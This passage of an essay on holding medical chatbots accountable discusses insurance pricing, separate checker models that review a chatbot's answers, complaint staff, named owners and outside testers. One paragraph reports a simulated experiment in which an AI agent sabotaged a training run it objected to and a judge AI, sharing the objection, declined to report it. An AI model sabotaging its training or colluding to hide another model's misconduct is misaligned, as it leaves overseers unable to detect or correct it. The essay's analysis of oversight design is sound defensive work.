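An insurer that mistook the careless chatbot for the careful one would collect $2.5 million and pay out $20 million. If it made the opposite mistake, a rival could take the customer by charging less. The insurer therefore has good reason to test the chatbots, read the complaints and ask about updates. A patient who saw the two prices would know which chatbot the insurer considered safer, without understanding language models.

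The table also shows how the price can mislead. If few victims claim, even the careless chatbot looks cheap to insure, and victims often won't claim if they don't know the advice was wrong or are ashamed of what they asked. A payout limit hides most of the difference between the two. If courts decided that companies were not liable for bad advice, premiums would fall but patients would be no safer. With a new service, the insurer has few past claims to go on and may be guessing.

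Patients would also have to see the price, and companies don't usually publish what they pay for insurance. A regulator could require them to publish the premium per user and any limit on the cover. Even if nobody reads the price, a victim can receive more than an unsecured creditor's share of what is left after the company collapses, provided the policy still covers claims.

### A checker that did not write the answer

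Auditors and insurers mostly learn about a bad answer after a patient has read it. DeBardeleben proposes a control that works earlier: whatever proposes an action should not be its sole approver and auditor. In this design, one component drafts a change, and a critic examines the draft and the evidence behind it. A gate holds sensitive actions for further approval. An auditor later reads the whole record for drift that no single step would reveal, such as software gaining slightly more authority every week.

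In the hospital, one model could write the answer, and another, with access to the patient's operation notes, could stop any reply that told her to wait when she needed a nurse. This is practical at any size, because software can check five million answers a day. Grow Therapy already uses a separate safety model to check its clients' messages in a similar way.

A checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. DeBardeleben describes a simulated experiment by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. A second AI, acting as judge, read the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

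Models can also share blind spots that have nothing to do with objections. If the hospital's chatbot gives 500 harmful answers a day and the checker misses a random tenth of them, 50 reach patients. If half of the harmful answers come from an error that both models share, the checker misses all 250 and a tenth of the rest, so 275 reach patients. Using models from different companies should help, but DeBardeleben warns that such models are often trained on similar data and fail in similar ways. Giving the checker different information is probably better, and so is a simple rule that sends every message about fluid from a wound to the night nurse.

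The principle applies to people too. If the surgeon designs the chatbot, approves its updates and writes the yearly report on its performance, he is the proposer, approver and auditor. Even if he were scrupulous, patients would have only his word for it.

A separate checker can stop a bad answer and leave a record that helps someone explain the answer later. But nobody can sanction the checker or the chatbot, and DeBardeleben is clear that the deployer remains responsible for both. Patients also have no way of knowing whether the checker exists.

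### Somebody to turn to

Knowles and Richards would argue that the public relies on institutions anyway, even though audits, premiums and checkers don't give a patient anyone to call. There is some support for this outside AI. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a survey of accountability research, cites work suggesting that impersonal, rule-based controls can help citizens trust public agencies.

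But impersonal controls can leave the patient out. An auditor can question a company and judge its answers without speaking to the person it harmed. The patient usually wants a remedy, such as treatment, compensation or a change that protects the next person. For that she needs someone who will listen to her case and can act on it.

It is less clear whether she needs to know that person's name. The book chapter on India's rules describes the appeal committees as entirely online and "face-less", yet they gave relief in nearly half of the appeals they resolved. However, the government appoints their members, and the chapter found almost no public information about their decisions, so outsiders can't judge whether those decisions were fair.

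A large service could divide the work so that patients have someone to turn to and nobody has to read five million answers.

| Who | Job | Power | What they stand to lose | What patients see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person for each complaint | Explains the answer and puts things right | Arranges care, corrects the answer, alerts the owner | Their job, if they ignore the complaint | A name and a deadline when they complain |
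| A named owner | Chooses the tests and approves updates | Can switch the service off | Position or licence, if they neglect written duties | A name, the duties, and a statement that they don't read every answer |
| Outside testers | Look for faults and publish what they find | Can withdraw a certificate or raise a premium | Money or accreditation, if they miss obvious faults | Test results and the date of the last test |

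The arrangement in the first row is affordable because its cost depends on the number of complaints, not the number of answers. If one user in 100 complains each year and each complaint takes half an hour, a service with a million users needs 5,000 hours of work a year, or three to four full-time staff. Each complaint should go to one person. ASHABot sent its hard questions to several supervisors at once, and most of those questions never got an agreed answer. Staff also need deadlines that suit the problem, since seven days may be soon enough for a deleted post but not for an infected wound.

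The owner has written duties, as senior managers in British banks do, because she should be held responsible for launching an untested update or ignoring a run of complaints, but not for each bad answer among millions. Specific duties are also harder for a government to use as a pretext for punishing her over something else.

The nurse on the complaints line, the owner and the outside testers have to share what they know. Suppose the woman with the leaking dressing rings the complaints number at eight in the morning. The nurse gives his name, has a doctor see her that day, and records what the chatbot told her. It is the third such complaint that week, so the owner turns off advice about wounds. The outside testers, who hadn't thought to test advice about dressings, ask their 60 questions and publish the result. All this comes too late to spare her the six hours she spent in bed with a wound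 that needed attention.

Any of the three could fail: complaint staff can be polite but unable to act, owners can be figureheads, and testers can depend on the company for their income. The arrangement is safer than a single named person only if those failures don't happen together, and they might if one executive hires the staff, appoints the owner and pays the testers. The arrangement also wouldn't suit every service. A therapy app with four employees could instead share a complaints office and a tester with other small companies, or limit its users to the number whose conversations its clinician can read.
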